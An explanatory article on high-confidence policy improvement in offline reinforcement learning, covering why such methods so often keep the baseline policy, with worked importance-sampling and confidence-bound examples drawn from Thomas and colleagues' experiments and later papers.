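# How often high-confidence policy improvement keeps the baseline policy

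## What does a high-confidence method return when it cannot certify a better policy?

A high-confidence policy improvement method keeps the existing policy when it cannot certify a new one. These methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow. They use records from a running system to work out a new policy, or way of choosing actions, and recommend switching only if a statistical test shows, at a confidence level the user sets, that the new policy is no worse than the old one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gave the approach its standard form, and most experiments on it date from 2015 to 2019. Newer papers, such as *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025), still compare their methods with it.

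Suppose a website picks an advertisement for each page a visitor opens, as in a case Thomas and colleagues used with data from a Fortune 20 company. The state is what the site has on record about the visitor at that moment, the action is the advertisement it shows, and a click brings a reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a returning visitor on a phone, for example, it might show advertisement A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one visitor's session, and its return is the sum of those rewards, usually with later rewards counting a little less. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest possible return and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. A policy's performance is its expected return, the average over all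 the sessions it could produce.

The baseline policy is the one the site uses today. The site's owner wants a better one but can't test every idea on live visitors, so they have to learn from the log of past sessions. Researchers call this batch or offline reinforcement learning. The simplest approach is an unconstrained learner, which returns whichever policy looks best on the log. But the log contains only what happened under the baseline's choices. If the baseline showed advertisement C to four people and two of them clicked, C looks very good, and an unconstrained learner may show it to everyone.

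High-confidence methods put a limit on how often that kind of mistake can happen. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15*, a set of slides for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, writes the condition as

Pr( V(A(D)) ≥ V(π_b) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the log, A is the learning algorithm, A(D) is the policy that the algorithm produces from the log, π_b is the baseline policy and V stands for performance. Delta (δ) is the allowed probability of returning a policy below the baseline, and the usual value of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence. More generally, the user can put any number in the baseline's place. That number is the safety bar.

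The probability in this condition applies to the algorithm, not to any one policy. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains that a given policy either meets the requirement or doesn't, so the probability is over the logs the algorithm might receive. If a thousand websites with identical visitors each collected their own log and ran the same method with δ at 0.05, we would expect at most 50 to switch to a worse policy. Some versions of the condition also allow a small loss. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) requires the new policy to perform no more than a margin ζ worse than the old one, so "improvement" in this literature can include a slightly worse policy.

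### Splitting the log and testing one candidate

The standard procedure first splits the trajectories into a training set and a test set. Thomas and colleagues put one fifth in the training set and four fifths in the test set. They use the training set to search for a single candidate policy. For each policy it considers, the algorithm predicts the lower bound that the test set will produce, given the number of test trajectories. Among policies with a predicted bound above the safety threshold, it picks the one with the best predicted performance. If there are none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound, which has the best chance of passing the test.

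For the safety test, the algorithm uses the untouched four fifths of the data to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, a number that the true performance exceeds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound reaches the safety bar, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it falls back to the baseline policy.

To compute the bound, the algorithm has to estimate how a policy would have done from sessions that a different policy generated. The usual tool is importance sampling, which reweights each recorded session by how much more or less likely it would have been under the candidate. For a trajectory with T steps, the weight is the product over all steps of the candidate's probability for the recorded action divided by the baseline's probability for it:

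w = [π_c(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_c(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

and the estimate is the average of w times the return. Suppose the baseline shows A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the candidate swaps the two numbers. A two-page session in which the visitor saw B twice gets a weight of 4 × 4 = 16, because the candidate would produce such sessions sixteen times as often. A session with A twice gets 1/16. The estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average over many logs, provided the baseline gives some probability to everything the candidate might do.

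The average alone is not enough, because it could be high by luck. Brunskill's slides use Hoeffding's inequality to turn it into a lower bound. If the n reweighted returns all lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true performance is no lower than

average − b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Suppose for simplicity that b is 1, the baseline's performance is 0.20, and the candidate averages 0.23 on 1,000 test sessions. The subtracted margin is then 0.039 and the bound is 0.191, so the candidate fails even though its average is higher than the baseline's performance. With 4,000 sessions and the same average, the margin halves, the bound rises to 0.211, and the candidate passes. In practice, importance weights make b much larger than 1, which is the main reason the test fails so often on small logs.

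Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of computing the bound: a concentration inequality related to Hoeffding's, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data; Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed; and a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the average varies. Thomas and colleagues call a method safe if its guarantee assumes only that the environment follows fixed rules, and semi-safe if it also relies on a false but reasonable assumption, as the t-test and the bootstrap do. Even the fixed-rules assumption is doubtful for advertising because visitors' tastes drift, and they note that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day for that reason.

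The split leaves less data for both the search and the test, since no trajectory is used in both, but it keeps the error rate within the limit the user set. Suppose the method tested two policies on the same data and returned one if either passed. Each test can wrongly pass a bad policy with probability δ, so the chance that at least one bad policy passes can be as high as 2δ, which is 10% when the user asked for 5%. A real search considers far more than two policies. The 2017 work on well-behaved machines gives the general upper bound, which is δ times the number of policies under consideration, up to a maximum of 1. With twenty policies and δ at 0.05, the bound reaches 1 and the guarantee can be worthless.

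One way to avoid this is to set data aside for a single test of one candidate. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) instead runs a t-test on several candidates and corrects for the number of tests; with one candidate, this reduces to the ordinary procedure. Sawarni and colleagues also test a short list of candidates and divide δ by the length of the list. All of these methods still search for candidates without using the test data.

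The choice of safety bar matters too. Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the baseline's performance and treated that estimate as exact. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) accounts for uncertainty in the baseline's performance by bounding the difference in performance between the candidate and baseline policies and testing whether that difference is above zero.

### No solution found, the baseline returned, and fallback state by state

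When the test fails, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues returns the message "no solution found" instead of a policy. The 2017 work on well-behaved machines includes this message in a wider framework of "Seldonian" algorithms, which keep the probability of behaviour the user wants to rule out below a limit the user chooses. It argues that there may be too little data for any algorithm to meet the limit, and that an algorithm forced to return a solution anyway would break its guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) likewise describes Seldonian algorithms as returning a solution only when there is enough evidence that the constraints will hold.

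An algorithm that answered "no solution found" to every log would satisfy the safety condition, since it would never return a bad policy. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that a method is useful, and researchers have to measure separately how often it returns a policy.

Other methods return the baseline policy itself. In the procedure of Cho and colleagues, the policy is a cutoff on a score (show the advertisement to everyone above it), and the procedure returns the old cutoff if no new one passes. Similarly, *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) keeps a driving program's current policy unless the lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) needs no separate test. It chooses the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline, across all the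 models of the environment that the data leave plausible. The baseline is one of the policies it can choose, and its gain over itself is zero, so the largest worst-case gain is never negative. If every other policy has a negative worst-case gain, the method returns the baseline.

For the website, these two outcomes have the same effect, because either way tomorrow's visitors see what today's visitors saw. Thomas and colleagues treat them as equivalent in Daedalus, the version of their algorithm that runs repeatedly as new data arrive. Daedalus keeps a list of approved policies that starts with only the initial policy, so the initial policy generates each new batch of sessions until a candidate passes. The outcomes differ when no policy is in use yet. A company building its first program to rank job applicants has no baseline, so "no solution found" leaves it without a program.

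State-wise fallback works on a finer scale. The best-known example is SPIBB, introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017). It copies the baseline's probability for any state-action pair that appears in the log fewer than N∧ times, and it optimises the rest. For example, the baseline might give advertisements A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for some type of visitor. If only C falls short of the threshold, SPIBB leaves C at 0.2 and moves the remaining 0.8 to whichever of A and B looks better. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the algorithm with this threshold as the practical approach to the problem.

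SPIBB always returns a policy, which may match the baseline nearly everywhere or nearly nowhere. It therefore has no direct counterpart to a fallback rate, the share of runs that end with the baseline or with "no solution found". The procedure of Sawarni and colleagues combines both kinds of fallback. It uses the baseline for each uncertain case, then tests the resulting policy as a whole and may reject it.

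### When keeping the baseline is right

A candidate that fails the test may be worse than the baseline, in which case rejecting it was correct, or it may be better, but there was too little data to show it. There are four possible cases, because the candidate may or may not be better than the baseline and may pass or fail the test.

| Candidate's true performance | Test passes | Test fails |
|---|---|---|
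| At or above the safety bar | Accepted improvement | Missed improvement |
| Below the safety bar | Error | Correct fallback |

Delta limits only the probability of accepting a worse policy, not the probability of missing a better one. The fallback rate counts missed improvements together with correct fallbacks. Suppose a method runs on 100 different logs, and the candidate is truly better in 60 of them. If the test detects a quarter of those, it accepts 15 and misses 45. If it also rejects all 40 bad candidates, the fallback rate is 85%, and a little over half of the fallbacks are missed improvements. If instead 85 candidates are bad and all rejected, and the 15 good ones all pass, the fallback rate is still 85%, but the test has missed no improvements.

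Cho and colleagues ran experiments close to both extremes. In two artificial datasets and one from a French trial of job-search counselling, at least half of the available cutoffs were better than the baseline. A version of the 2015 method that uses a concentration inequality still found none of them at any error limit they tried. Most of those fallbacks to the baseline must count as missed improvements, but not necessarily all, because the one cutoff tested in a given run could have been no better than the baseline.

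In a third artificial dataset, the baseline of treating nobody was the best available policy, so every change was a mistake and a fallback rate near 100% is the correct result. Picking the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, without a test, made things worse in more than 80% of runs. The methods that used a test all stayed below their error limits.

This sorting is possible only in a simulation, where the experimenter can look up the candidate's true performance. The website's owner sees "no solution found" and can't tell which kind it was.

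### What the studies plot

Few papers report the fallback rate under that name. Cho and colleagues plot the pass rate, which is 100% minus the fallback rate. Sawarni and colleagues plot an improvement rate, the probability of returning a policy strictly better than the baseline, and a mistake rate, the probability of returning a worse one. Leaving aside exact ties, subtracting both from 100% gives the fallback rate.

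The mistake rate, which other papers call the error rate, is the figure to compare with δ, the limit the user sets. It is often far below that limit. Thomas and colleagues allowed 5% and observed no errors in a small gridworld or in the advertising task, and fewer than 0.6% in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill. An error rate that low is a sign that the test was stricter than the user asked for, and a stricter test misses more improvements.

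Most plots show true performance, which the experimenters estimate by running the returned policy many times in the simulator. For the three tasks just mentioned, Thomas and colleagues used between 10,000 and 100,000 simulated trajectories per estimate. True performance differs from the certified lower bound, which the test computes from the log. A policy with a true performance of 0.6 may have a certified bound of 0.25, and someone running the method on real data would know only the bound.

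"Normalised" has two meanings. Thomas and colleagues scale returns between the lowest and highest possible values, so a baseline may score 0.2. Laroche and colleagues divide the improvement over the baseline by the improvement an optimal policy would bring, so the baseline scores 0 and the optimum 1. In their gridworld, the raw performance of the baseline is 0.4 and that of the optimum is 0.6. A policy with a raw performance of 0.5 therefore also scores 0.5 on their scale, but one with 0.3 scores −0.5, and any negative score means the policy is worse than the baseline.

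Laroche and colleagues also report the 1% CVaR (conditional value at risk), the mean performance over the worst 1% of runs. They generated 100,000 datasets for each setting, so this is an average over the worst thousand. In their gridworld, one competing method, which lowers the estimated reward of rarely seen actions, had a very good mean, but its CVaR showed that some runs on small datasets ended in catastrophically bad policies.

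A mean curve also conceals the fallback rate, and for the same reason. Every run that ends in fallback contributes exactly the baseline's performance to the average, and every other run contributes the baseline's performance plus whatever the accepted policy gained. So

mean = baseline + (1 − fallback rate) × average gain of accepted policies

Suppose the baseline's performance is 0.2 and the plotted mean is 0.6. Half the runs may have kept the baseline while the other half reached a perfect 1.0, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Or every run may have accepted a new policy with performance 0.6. The plotted mean is the same in both cases, but a website owner with a single log would have about a 50% chance of keeping the baseline in the first case and little or no chance in the second.

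The formula does give an upper bound on the fallback rate. No accepted policy can improve on the baseline by more than the best possible policy would, so the fallback rate is at most 1 − (mean − baseline) / (best − baseline). For the numbers above, that is one half. In the Mountain Car experiment of Thomas and colleagues, the baseline's performance was about 0.2, and with 200 trajectories the t-test and bootstrap versions reached a mean of roughly 0.6 over 100 trials. Anywhere from none to about half of those trials may have ended in fallback. The paper's results determine the rate only at the bottom of the curve, where the concentration-inequality version with 50 trajectories did not change the policy in any trial, a fallback rate of 100%.

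The 1% CVaR can distinguish the two ways of getting a mean of 0.6. If half the runs fell back and none did worse than the baseline, the worst 1% are all fallbacks and the CVaR is 0.2. If every run reached 0.6, the CVaR is 0.6. But like the mean, the CVaR doesn't give the fallback rate. When no run does worse than the baseline, the CVaR equals the baseline's performance whether a method falls back in 2% of runs or 98%, so finding the rate requires counting the runs that kept the baseline.

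## Why do small datasets so often end in fallback?

On a small log, even a candidate that is clearly better than the baseline will usually fail the safety test, because an apparent gain doesn't count if it could plausibly be luck. The test is one-sided, meaning the candidate is presumed to be below the safety bar unless the data would be very surprising if it were. The chance that a truly better candidate passes is the test's power, and δ sets no minimum for it. Cho and colleagues attribute the frequent return to the baseline in earlier methods partly to safety checks with too little power.

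### The chance that a better policy passes

The chance of passing depends on how large the gain is, how noisy the weighted returns are, how many trajectories reach the test and how strict δ is. Suppose m trajectories reach the test. The algorithm reweights their returns and takes the average, X̄. For large m, this average behaves roughly like a draw from a normal distribution centred on the candidate's true performance, with standard deviation σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of a single weighted return. The test passes if

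X̄ − zσ/√m ≥ safety bar

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ, which is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. Write g for the gain, meaning the candidate's true performance minus the safety bar. The average is then the safety bar, plus g, plus a random error of σ/√m times a standard normal variable Z. When we put this into the condition, the safety bar cancels, and the test passes whenever Z ≥ z − g√m/σ. The normal curve is symmetric, so

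Pr(pass) = Φ( g√m/σ − z )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Cho and colleagues use the same expression, with estimates in place of g and σ, to predict which cutoffs are likely to pass.

Suppose a website's baseline has a performance of 0.2 and a candidate has a true performance of 0.3, so g is 0.1. Let σ be 1, δ be 0.05, and the log have 100 trajectories, of which 80 go to the test. Returns between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5 before reweighting, so σ = 1 means that reweighting has at least doubled it. The standard error is 0.112 and the test subtracts a margin of 0.184, so the candidate needs an average of 0.384 on the test set to pass. It reaches that average in about 23% of logs. In the other 77%, the site keeps the baseline even though the candidate is better.

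The fallback rates for this gain, and for gains half and twice as large, are:

| Trajectories in the log | Gain 0.05 | Gain 0.1 | Gain 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 84% | 65% |
| 100 | 88% | 77% | 44% |
| 500 | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 36% | 1% | under 0.1% |

To find how much data a given pass rate needs, we can solve the formula for m. For a pass rate of 80%, which clinical trials often aim for, g√m/σ has to reach 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487, so

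m = ( 2.487 σ / g )²

This gives 618 test trajectories for a gain of 0.1, or a log of about 775. Because the gain is squared, halving it quadruples the data needed, so a gain of 0.05 needs a log of about 3,100. In the table, a gain of 0.05 with 2,000 trajectories likewise has the same 36% fallback rate as a gain of 0.1 with 500. Doubling the noise also quadruples the data needed. A company that has tuned its policy for years probably has only small gains left, so it would need far more data to certify one than a company starting from a poor policy.

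Because a candidate needs luck to pass the test, the estimated gains of those that pass are too high. In the example with 100 trajectories, every accepted candidate has an estimated gain of at least 0.184, although the true gain is 0.1. The test correctly accepts these policies as better than the baseline, but a site owner who relied on the estimates would see a smaller gain than expected after deployment.

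Real applications can be much harder than this example, and even 13,000 observations can be a very small dataset. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, tested policies for sending text messages to the users of a large consumer technology company. They had 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 observations to select and evaluate them with. Two outcomes, user retention and message cost, had to stay within set limits. For each policy and limit, they divided the estimated distance to the limit by its standard error, which gives g√m/σ in the formula above. The smallest values were around 0.008. With the 10% error limit they used, the formula gives a policy at that value a 10.1% chance of passing, compared with 10% for a policy exactly on the limit. An 80% pass rate would take about 70,000 times as much data, or some 900 million observations. This is the worst case, since other policies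 had larger ratios.

### Candidates that were never better

The calculation so far assumes that the algorithm has found a better policy and only has to prove it. But the algorithm picks its candidate with the training set, which in the standard procedure is a fifth of the log. With 100 trajectories, it has 20 to search with, and if σ is 1, its estimate of each policy's performance has a standard error of 0.22. Suppose it compares twenty policies that are all exactly as good as the baseline, with independent errors in their estimates. On average, the best-looking one will appear 0.42 better than the baseline, so a policy with a true gain of 0.1 could easily lose to it. In practice, the algorithm estimates every policy from the same 20 trajectories, so similar policies get similar errors, which reduces this effect. But a real search covers far more than twenty policies, which increases it.

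Thomas and colleagues write that when the simplest version of their method has few trajectories, its search tends to find a policy that is predicted to perform exceptionally well and pass easily but then fails on the test set. Cho and colleagues report the same problem for a single cutoff chosen on a small tuning set, where the estimated chance of passing tends to be too high.

Together, the two problems make fallback more common. Suppose that with 100 trajectories the search finds a candidate with a gain of 0.1 in 60% of logs and one slightly worse than the baseline in the rest. The method falls back 77% of the time in the first case and a little over 95% of the time in the second, or about 84% of the time overall. A method with a perfect search would fall back that often with only 50 trajectories. Moving trajectories from the test set to the training set would improve the candidates but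 also widen the margin they have to clear.

### How the three usual bounds differ

The formula above uses a normal approximation, which is about the least demanding of the usual tests. The three bounds that Thomas and colleagues compared rely on different assumptions about the weighted returns, and those with weaker assumptions subtract more from the average. Let X₁ to X_m be the weighted returns in the test set, with average X̄ and sample standard deviation s.

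The bound from Student's t-test is

X̄ − t × s/√m

where t is the 1 − δ percentile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For δ = 0.05 it is about 1.68 with 40 trajectories and approaches 1.645 as m grows. The central limit theorem makes the test's assumption of a normal average nearly true for a large enough test set, but how large depends on how skewed the returns are.

The concentration inequality replaces every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. If Ȳ and s_Y are the average and standard deviation of the returns after this change, the bound is

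Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)) − s_Y √( 2 ln(2/δ) / m )

Lowering the largest returns can only lower the expected average, so a lower bound on the average of the truncated returns is also a lower bound on the candidate's performance. The inequality assumes only that the returns are independent and never negative, so if rewards can be negative, the user has to shift and rescale them first. Thomas and colleagues choose the cutoff c with one twentieth of the test data and compute the bound with the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes this kind of truncation and requires that c not depend on the data used to compute the bound.

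The third bound uses a bootstrap called BCa, for "bias-corrected and accelerated". The algorithm draws m returns at random from the m it has, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 2,000 times and sorts the 2,000 averages. A simple bootstrap would take the 100th lowest as the 95% bound. BCa takes the one at rank 2,001 × Φ(z_L), where

z_L = z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀))

The number z₀ depends on how many of the resampled averages fall below X̄. The number a measures skewness, based on how the average changes when each trajectory is left out in turn. If both are zero, z_L is −1.645 and the rank is again about 100. Weighted returns usually have a long upper tail, which makes both numbers positive and moves the bound to a higher rank. The method assumes that the returns in the test set are representative of those that could have occurred, including the rare large ones.

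The amount of data needed depends heavily on the test's assumptions. Suppose that weighted returns in the earlier example, with a gain of 0.1 and σ = 1, can be as large as 10. A candidate passes about half the time when the margin that a bound subtracts equals the gain. This takes about 270 test trajectories with the t-test, 2,100 with the empirical Bernstein inequality (the concentration inequality above without truncation, so c is 10), and 15,000 with Hoeffding's inequality. Including the training set, the logs would have to contain roughly 340, 2,600 and 18,700 trajectories. With a log of 1,000, the t-test falls back 12% of the time, while the empirical Bernstein version would fall back in more than 99% of runs and Hoeffding's in practically all of them.

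The difference comes from how each bound uses the largest possible return. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so its margin is proportional to 10/√m. The empirical Bernstein inequality has one term for the measured noise and another for the range, and the range term shrinks faster, in proportion to 10/m. Its noise term is still about 1.65 times as large as the t-test's margin, so it would need 2.7 times as many trajectories even without the range term. Truncating returns at a lower c would reduce the range term with little loss if few returns exceeded c. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the bootstrap as about ten times as data-efficient as concentration inequalities, which is close to the ratio of 2,100 to 270.

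The range term is enough to explain why the concentration-inequality version never changed the policy in the smallest Mountain Car experiment. Of the 50 trajectories, 40 went to the test, and the algorithm used 2 of those to choose c and 38 to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues require c to be at least 1, and even at that minimum, the range term subtracts 0.23 from the truncated average. The safety bar was about 0.2, so a candidate would have needed a truncated average of about 0.43 to pass, even before the bound subtracted anything for noise.

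Thomas and colleagues also simulated how often each method's lower bound exceeds the true mean, which a 95% bound is allowed to do up to 5% of the time. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and a long upper tail, and computed a 95% lower bound from each sample. Over 100,000 trials, the concentration inequality made no errors at any sample size. The t-test erred less than 5% of the time on small samples and approached 5% on large ones. BCa stayed at about 5% throughout.

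The concentration inequality was therefore far stricter than the 5% limit required. BCa did well here, but the gamma distribution that Thomas and colleagues chose has a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of only 1.4, while weighted returns can have a skewness of 30 or more. They acknowledge that both the t-test and BCa can err more often than δ allows on some distributions.

Researchers are still working on tighter bounds that don't need the normal assumption. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025), for example, derives such bounds for problems with a single decision per trajectory by treating the data as a series of bets. Problems with many decisions per trajectory are harder because the importance weights are multiplied across decisions, which can make them vary widely.

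### Long trajectories and very large weights

The example's σ of 1 is low for trajectories longer than a few steps. The importance weight is the product of one ratio per step, so a ratio of 2 at every step gives a weight of 1,024 after ten steps. The weighted returns therefore have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most are close to zero and a few very large ones make up much of the average.

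Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured this in a simplified Mountain Car task with 20 steps per trajectory. They reweighted 100,000 trajectories to evaluate a policy that was an improvement step away from the one that had generated the data. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. They then computed four 95% lower bounds from the same data:

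| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson (uses the whole distribution of observed returns) | 0.055 |
| Truncated concentration inequality | 0.154 |

Performance can't be below zero, so the first two bounds are uninformative. Truncation at the best threshold, around 100, raises the empirical Bernstein bound from −129,703 to 0.154, but even with 100,000 trajectories the bound is still 0.037 below the average. If the baseline's performance had been 0.17, the method would have kept the baseline.

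In an extreme case, most of the log may carry no information about the candidate. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) gives an example with two actions and a horizon of H steps. The only reward is 1, for choosing the first action at every step. The baseline picks either action with equal probability, and the candidate always picks the first, which is the best possible policy. If H is 10, a recorded trajectory matches the candidate's choices with probability 1/1,024. A matching trajectory gets a weight of 1,024, and every other trajectory gets a weight of zero.

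Only 9% of logs with 100 trajectories contain a match. The other 91% give an estimate of 0 for the candidate's performance, although its true performance is 1. Importance sampling is still unbiased, because the few logs with a match give estimates of at least 10.24. But when logs contain fewer than about 710 trajectories, more than half of them give an estimate of 0.

A single match isn't enough to pass the t-test either. With one match among m trajectories, the average and its standard error are both 1,024/m. The test subtracts at least 1.645 standard errors from the average, so the bound is negative for any m. With two matches, the average is about 1.41 standard errors above zero, which is still too little. With three, it is about 1.73 standard errors above zero, and the candidate passes. The large values that raise the average raise the estimated noise too, which is also why the t-test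 errs too rarely on such data.

An 80% chance of three matches requires about 4,400 test trajectories, and so a log of about 5,500. The gain here is almost 1, the maximum on this scale, yet a gain of 0.1 with σ = 1 needed only 775. The 5,500 figure also assumes that the search has already found the candidate. The training set from a log of that size has only about a two-in-three chance of containing a match, and without one the algorithm has no reward to learn from.

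Guo and colleagues give an example in which the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with the horizon H. The variance of the importance sampling estimate from n trajectories is (2^H − 1)/n, so a standard error of 0.1 requires about 102,000 trajectories when H is 10 and about 105 million when H is 20. They also consider weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories and usually has a lower variance. In this example, it estimates 0 until the first match and 1 afterwards, but the average number of trajectories needed to get a match still grows as 2^H. They mention that this matters for tutoring systems that make dozens of decisions per student and dialogue systems that may need dozens of responses per conversation.

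Both theorems concern the worst case. How quickly the weights grow depends on how far the candidate moves from the baseline. If the policies choose between two actions with fixed probabilities, the average squared weight for one step is the sum, over the actions, of the candidate's probability squared divided by the baseline's probability. Over H steps, it is this number to the power H. For a baseline that chooses each action with probability 0.5, this gives:

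| Candidate's probabilities | Average squared weight per step | Standard deviation of the weight, 10 steps | Standard deviation of the weight, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.04 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.36 | 4.5 | 22 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |

The data needed grow with the square of the noise. If the returns themselves vary little, certifying the same gain over ten steps takes about 43 times as much data for the second candidate as for the first. A cautious candidate is therefore much easier to evaluate, but its gain is usually smaller, and smaller gains take more data to certify. Some remedies keep the candidate close to the baseline, and others shorten the effective horizon. Guo and colleagues, for example, reduce the worst-case growth from 2^H to 2^(H/J) when both policies choose among the same fixed blocks of at least J steps.

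The exponential growth comes from importance sampling, which uses the recorded actions and their probabilities and assumes nothing about how the states are related. Methods that make such assumptions can avoid it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites work by Kallus and Uehara (2022) in which the lowest achievable variance grows polynomially with the horizon. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that a number of trajectories proportional to the seventh power of the horizon is enough to estimate a policy's performance to a given accuracy. The proof assumes that the value of each action is a linear function of known features and that the log covers, to some degree, everything a policy might do.

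A polynomial guarantee isn't necessarily an improvement for short trajectories. When H is 10, H⁷ is 10 million and 2^H is 1,024. Ignoring the other factors in both formulas, H⁷ becomes smaller than 2^H only from 37 steps onwards. The polynomial guarantee also gives an amount of data that is sufficient, and a method may need much less in practice. But if the assumptions about the features are wrong, the estimate's error can exceed the theorem's error bound, and this may not be detectable from the log.

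## How many trajectories did importance-sampling tests need before the first change?

In Thomas and colleagues' Mountain Car experiments, the first policy change took about 50 trajectories with the bootstrap and several hundred with the concentration inequality. Trajectories in Mountain Car are short, and the initial policy was poor. The advertising task needed more data. Thomas and colleagues introduced the answer "no solution found" to this setting but didn't count how often their algorithm returned it, so most of the fallback rates below are bounds derived from other results.

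In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) renamed "high confidence policy improvement" to "safe policy improvement". He thought the old name wrongly implied that the method would improve the policy with high confidence, when it guarantees only that it is unlikely to return a worse one.

### How the search picks a candidate

The algorithm scores each policy by its predicted performance if its predicted lower bound is high enough to pass the test, and by that lower bound if not. Thomas and colleagues predict performance with weighted importance sampling, which is biased but less noisy than ordinary importance sampling. They search for the highest-scoring policy with CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser that tries random variations of a policy's parameters and moves towards the ones that score best.

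The predicted bound tends to be too optimistic for the policies that the search ranks highest. In the t-test version, the algorithm averages the weighted returns in the training set and uses their standard deviation to subtract the margin that a test set of the planned size would require. This margin accounts for sampling error in the test set but not in the training set, where the error is larger. The test set has four times as many trajectories, so the training average has twice the standard error, and a margin of 1.645 standard errors on the test set is only 0.82 standard errors on the training set.

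Under the normal approximation, a policy exactly as good as the baseline clears that smaller margin by luck about 21% of the time, but would pass the real test only 5% of the time. These percentages don't depend on the size of the log, but a lucky policy's apparent gain shrinks as the log grows. A policy with a real gain can therefore outscore it on a large log, while on a small log the lucky policy often scores highest and then fails the test.

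Thomas lists this among the method's open problems because in some preliminary tests the algorithm still often predicted that a candidate would pass when it didn't. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), which presents the same algorithm for recommendation systems, repeats the warning about a "cold start", when a system has just begun to collect data.

### Keeping the candidate near the initial policy

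To reduce this overfitting, Thomas and colleagues limit how far the candidate can move from the initial policy π₀. The algorithm searches only among mixtures

α × π(a|s) + (1 − α) × π₀(a|s)

where π can be any policy and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the mixture is the initial policy, and at α = 1 the search is unrestricted. If the initial policy chooses an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture can give that action any probability from 0.2 to 0.7.

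The limit also keeps the importance weights down. In this example, the largest possible ratio for one step falls from 1/0.4 = 2.5 to 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. Over ten such steps, the largest possible weight falls from about 9,500 to about 270.

A small α prevents overfitting but also rules out the best policies. The algorithm therefore chooses α by k-fold cross-validation, without using the test data. It divides the training set into k parts. For each value of α, it searches for a policy on all parts but one, scores that policy on the part it left out, and repeats this for each part. It then uses the α with the best average score to search again on the whole training set.

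Thomas and colleagues set k to 20 or to half the number of training trajectories, whichever is smaller. With a log of 50 trajectories, the training set has 10, which are split into five parts of two. This makes the choice of α very noisy, but even a rough limit can stop the search from following a few lucky trajectories to a policy far from π₀.

### Daedalus

In each round, Daedalus, the version for a system in use, generates a batch of new trajectories with the approved policy that has the best predicted performance. It adds one fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, then searches for a candidate and tests it. A candidate joins the approved list if it passes the test and its predicted performance is higher than that of every policy already on the list. Daedalus can therefore keep the initial policy even when a candidate passes the test.

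Daedalus empties the test set after each approval because those trajectories influenced which policy would collect the next batch, and so which candidate comes next. Reusing them to test that candidate would mean the test was no longer independent of the search. However, emptying the set leaves much less data for the next test. In Mountain Car, with 50 new trajectories per round, the next candidate would be tested on only 40 trajectories.

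Thomas and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps all the test data. They argue that the dependence is weak and matters less than the strictness of the concentration inequality. The dependence also doesn't arise before the first change, because the initial policy generates all the data until then.

In both versions, δ limits the chance of error in each round, not over the whole run. With δ at 0.05, the probability of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds can be as high as k × 0.05. A Mountain Car run of 900 trajectories has 18 rounds, so the upper limit is 90%.

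### The experiments

Thomas and colleagues used three tasks, with δ = 0.05 in all of them.

| Task | Runs | New trajectories per round | Trajectories plotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 gridworld | 100 | 100 | 1,400 |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 50 | 900 |
| Digital marketing | 10 | 50 to 500 | 3,000 |

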